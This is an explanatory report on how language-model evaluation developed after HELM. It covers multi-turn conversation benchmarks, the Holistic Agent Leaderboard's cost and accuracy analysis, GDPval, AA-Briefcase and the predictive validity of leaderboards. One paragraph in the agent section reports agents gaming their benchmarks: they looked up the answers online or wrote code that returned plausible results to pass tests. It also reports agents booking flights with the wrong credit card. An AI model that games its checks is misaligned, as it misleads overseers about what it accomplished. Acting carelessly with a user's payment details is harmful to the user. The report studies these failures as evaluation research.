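Each item in HELM's 2022 tests gave the model a complete prompt and scored its reply. But people often explain what they want as they go along, or hand over a job that takes many steps. Liang and colleagues ended their paper with a long list of what HELM lacked, and much of it concerned this kind of practical use.

HELM didn't test models on writing advertising copy, stories or emails, though companies were already selling tools that used language models for this. It had no clinical, financial, educational or customer-service text, and its legal material was not very realistic. It also didn't test planning or measure what a model was like to use. Liang and colleagues expected a forthcoming study by Lee and colleagues to address the experience of using a model. HELM also couldn't compare results for people of different ages or incomes, or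 for native and non-native speakers of English.

Evaluators have since filled many of the gaps in subject matter. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), for example, gives models the everyday work of an investment banking associate, a management consultant, a lawyer at a large firm and a primary care doctor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists about 40 tests that the company has run, and several of them match items on HELM's list:

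| Missing from HELM in 2022 | Later test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical text | HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics by physicians |
| Customer service | τ³-Banking | Solving bank customers' problems with the help of a large knowledge base |
| Realistic legal work | Harvey LAB-AA | 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law |
| User experience | AA-PersonalityBench | 30 personality traits in a model's way of communicating |

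The gaps related to users have lasted longer. The same list has no test of teaching and no test that compares results across groups of people. AA-PersonalityBench covers only part of what Liang and colleagues meant by user experience, because a model can have a pleasant manner and still not give people what they wanted.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Most early tests of conversation, such as MT-Bench, were series of requests that an evaluator could mark one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) instead tested what happens when a user reveals the details of a single task bit by bit.

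"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and divided each into pieces. One problem from GSM8K asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay with 12 more each hour. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and must then correct that answer.

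GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw the whole instruction, chose which fact to reveal next and worded it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to add. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each of three formats, which came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. These are the average scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time:

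| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

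Gemini did about as well with all the pieces in one message (middle column), so dividing the instructions lost little or no information. Across all the models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the pieces arrived separately. Scores fell as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, as for the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that the user had not confirmed. In a smaller trial with two models, splitting an instruction over just two messages lowered scores.

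Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lack of ability. For each instruction, they define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled.

These definitions make that result likely. On four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has an aptitude and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that succeeds in only three. Aptitude barely falls until the model fails almost every time. Still, the result means that models could often solve a task in at least some runs, so a user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start over with all the details in one message.

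The simulated user also behaves differently from a real one. It never gives two facts at once, which may exaggerate the problem. But it always supplies every necessary fact eventually and rarely changes the subject, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, though nobody can tell from the simulations alone whether they do.

### Newer models and their own mistakes

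Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Average scores fell by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but Luna had the smallest drop, so a ranking based on single prompts wouldn't have identified the model whose score fell least in conversation.

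These figures don't show that the problem has shrunk by half since the original experiment, because the original 39% is a relative drop and the set-ups differ. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in the new one, where the temperature was zero and only the final answer counted. In the new experiment, Luna and Grok lost less than the older GPT-4o but still lost a good deal. None of the five models tested led the general rankings at the end of 2026.

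One explanation for the drop is that models rely too much on their own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues tested a version in which the user repeated every fact in a final message. GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same pieces with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score.

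Li and colleagues tested this more directly by taking finished conversations, replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It greatly improved calls to software tools but made programming results worse, perhaps because the replaced replies contained most of the program the model had to finish.

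They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the effect of the replies, because each conversation had about six chances to improve, and even identical reruns sometimes came out differently. When they compared edited versions of 40 of Qwen's conversations with unedited reruns, they found a smaller average gain of about 8 points.

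*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found the same drop in another kind of task, questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model when each received the full question, but the two scored the same when they received it in pieces.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions instead of a simulated user. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Real questions make the test more realistic, but the drop is harder to interpret because a patient's follow-up question may be more difficult than the first. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the task stays the same and only the way the user presents it changes.

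Researchers disagree about why models do worse in conversation than with a single prompt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misunderstand what users intend but keep the ability to do the task. Training results support the second part of this claim. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models, without help from a stronger model, to behave in a conversation as they would if given the whole instruction at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance.

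A general suite could test for this weakness with fairly little work by dividing questions it already uses. Laban and colleagues needed one to four hours of manual checking to prepare around 100 instructions for each task.

### What agents cost and how they behave

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) applies HELM's approach to agents, testing them under common conditions and on several metrics. For its first results, Kapoor and colleagues did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover programming, web navigation, scientific research and customer service.

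HAL plots accuracy against cost and draws a line, which it calls the Pareto frontier, through the agents that offer the best accuracy for the money. An agent falls below the line if a mixture of other agents would solve more tasks for the same money. Suppose one agent costs $1 per task and solves 20% of tasks, and another costs $5 per task and solves 60%. Giving half the tasks to each would solve 40% at an average of $3 per task, so an agent that solves 35% at $3 per task falls below the line.

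On eight of the nine benchmarks, the most expensive run fell below the line. GPT-5 solved 30% of ScienceAgentBench tasks, while o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On a web-navigation test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of nine cases, but this doesn't make it a good choice for most users. HAL counts using no agent as an option, with no cost and no successes, so the agent with the most successes per dollar is always on the frontier, even if it fails nearly every task. A company that needs most of its tasks done should look only at the part of the frontier above the accuracy it requires. It also needs current prices, since the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. HAL also reports how many tokens each agent used, and that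 number doesn't change when prices do.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their results. They used Docent, a program that uses language models to read logs, to search 1,634 runs on three benchmarks for particular behaviours. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote code that returned a plausible result to pass the tests. In a customer-service benchmark, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

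Some failures were partly due to the tests themselves. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, although the obstacle may not always have caused the failure. The official few-shot scaffold for TAU-bench, the customer-service test, included real test tasks among its examples. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this leak. Kapoor and colleagues found it in the logs only after they had paid for the runs, and they threw the results out.

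Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search logs for bad behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. This check can reveal false alarms but not cases the models missed, so there may well be more shortcuts than the researchers found.

Running such a suite regularly is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses cost figures from HAL, in which the median costs of a single run on seven benchmarks add up to about $790, and the most expensive run on one of them cost $2,829. Using the same logic as HELM's adaptive testing, Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and ranked the agents in nearly the same order, even when they used unfamiliar scaffolds. The predicted scores were much less accurate than the rankings, so a company that needs to know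 how often an agent will fail, not only which agent is best, should still run the full set.

### GDPval and its professional graders

A program can check whether code runs or a booking is correct, but much office work produces reports, spreadsheets or slides that a person has to judge. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to write the tasks and grade the results. The researchers work at OpenAI, and the models they tested included OpenAI's own.

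GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task comes with a human expert's finished product and would take an expert about seven hours.

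For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and the expert. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with the graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases. A competitor's model coming first offers some reassurance that OpenAI was fair.

Even with the labels removed, style could often reveal which model had produced an output. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude led partly because of its well-designed documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A firm with its own designers might therefore have been better off with GPT-5.

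Expert grading is slow. Each model produced three versions of each task and three professionals graded each version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model separately could take about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another. The experts' own verdicts are quite uncertain, since their agreement rate was only 71%.

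GDPval leaves out a large part of most jobs. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model can't ask a client what they meant or consult a colleague. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Given how badly models performed when the details arrived in pieces, a good GDPval score is weak evidence that a model could do the same work for a client who keeps adding requirements.

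In late 2026 the task set was still in use, in a different form, on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models by comparing their work in pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. If the ratings work like Elo scores in chess, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The ratings also don't show whether any of the three is as good as a human professional, which GDPval was originally designed to measure.

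### AA-Briefcase and messy projects

In GDPval, the model gets a clear request and at most a few dozen files. In AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, it has to find the relevant facts in a much larger and messier collection. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four business projects, each running over several weeks, with a total of 91 tasks. Specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months developing them. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the sources contradict each other.

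The score combines three judgments. The first uses a rubric to check whether the model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. The other two compare its work with another model's, one on the quality of the analysis and the other on how professional the presentation is. This should keep a polished but wrong report from scoring too well.

At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. The stronger models, as a group, passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced nothing usable, while the best ones more often overlooked a requirement. Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, and the cheapest model cost about four cents.

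The leading models have changed since then. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811 points, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Fable 5.2 with 1,781. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's overall index, so the strongest general model was not the strongest at this office work. Sonnet's lead over Opus is within the margin of error, but its lead over Fable 5.2 probably isn't. Opus 5.5 scored 115 points lower at two effort settings below its highest, a bigger difference than the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full, the best model from another company. The launch figures for complete success would be more useful to an employer than these ratings, but they describe models that now have successors.

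AA-Briefcase also tests long projects only in part, because the model does each task in a separate run. The tasks in a project share files and background, but the model never sees its own earlier work, so a bad assumption in the first week doesn't affect what it does in the fourth. Conversation tests suggest that models have trouble recovering from their own earlier mistakes, so this design may leave out one of the main difficulties of real projects.

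### Do the rankings hold outside the test?

Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model with a high HELM score could be wrong for some purposes, and one with a low score could be right for others. GPT-J, for example, scored poorly but was small and easy to adapt, which could make it the better choice for some companies. Buyers still use test scores to predict which model will serve them best, which raises the question of how accurate those predictions are.

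Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that evaluators should make predictive validity their main criterion. They define it as the correlation between a ranking on a benchmark's tasks and the ranking on tasks outside the benchmark. The position paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new controlled experiments.

Their main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their results on a public leaderboard, and the organizers then tested the agents on hidden tasks. In the planning part of the contest, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. In the part where agents carried out the work, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, so a team's public rank was almost useless for predicting its hidden rank.

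With only 13 teams, the true correlation in the second part could plausibly lie between −0.64 and 0.45. Even a correlation of 0.45 would be a poor basis for choosing an agent. The planning result is firmer and more encouraging, although planning scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. The 20 planning teams' public scores had only eight distinct values, and so many ties limit how well the public ranking can predict the hidden one.

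Patel and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty. An evaluator could hold back some tasks at random, or rank agents on some kinds of equipment and see whether the order holds for another, such as from chillers to hydraulic pumps. The hardest test rewords the tasks, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details. They suggest a score that rewards good average performance and subtracts points for instability:

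Score = *α* × average − *β* × variation in rank on new tasks − *γ* × spread of scores between tasks

They haven't yet chosen the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. The last term penalizes inconsistency, which it measures by the range of the middle half of the scores. If each task is a pass or a fail, that range is zero for an agent that fails almost everything, so that agent would lose no points, while one that passes 60% of its tasks would lose the maximum.

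Patel and colleagues say they would be wrong if, for instance, rankings on old and new tasks usually correlated at 0.85 or more, because the existing leaderboards would then be good enough. They describe the current evidence as too thin to confirm their position.

A larger problem is that all three tests compare one set of test tasks with another. A ranking could stay the same on hidden and reworded tasks and still predict usefulness at work poorly if all the tasks leave out the same thing. In one study that Patel and colleagues cite, two agent designs had similar scores on single requests, but one was about four times as fast on later requests because it reused its earlier results. Adding more hidden single requests would not have revealed this difference in speed.

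Testing models on real work is more direct. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave current agents three tasks that people at the organization had already done. Hong's later trial at Epoch AI shows what such a test can add to a leaderboard, because it found that no model met the standard for employees. But the selection deliberately favoured difficult tasks, and a handful of tasks from one research group can't represent other workplaces.

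A proper test of predictive validity would randomly assign jobs from the same pool of real work to several models, then record how often people had to correct the results and how much time they saved. Researchers could then compare the models' ranking on this work with their ranking on a benchmark. They would need many models to learn much from the comparison. If the correlation were 0.6 across ten models, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.89. With 50 models, the range would narrow to between 0.39 and 0.75. Few companies would try that many models, so several would probably have to pool their records.
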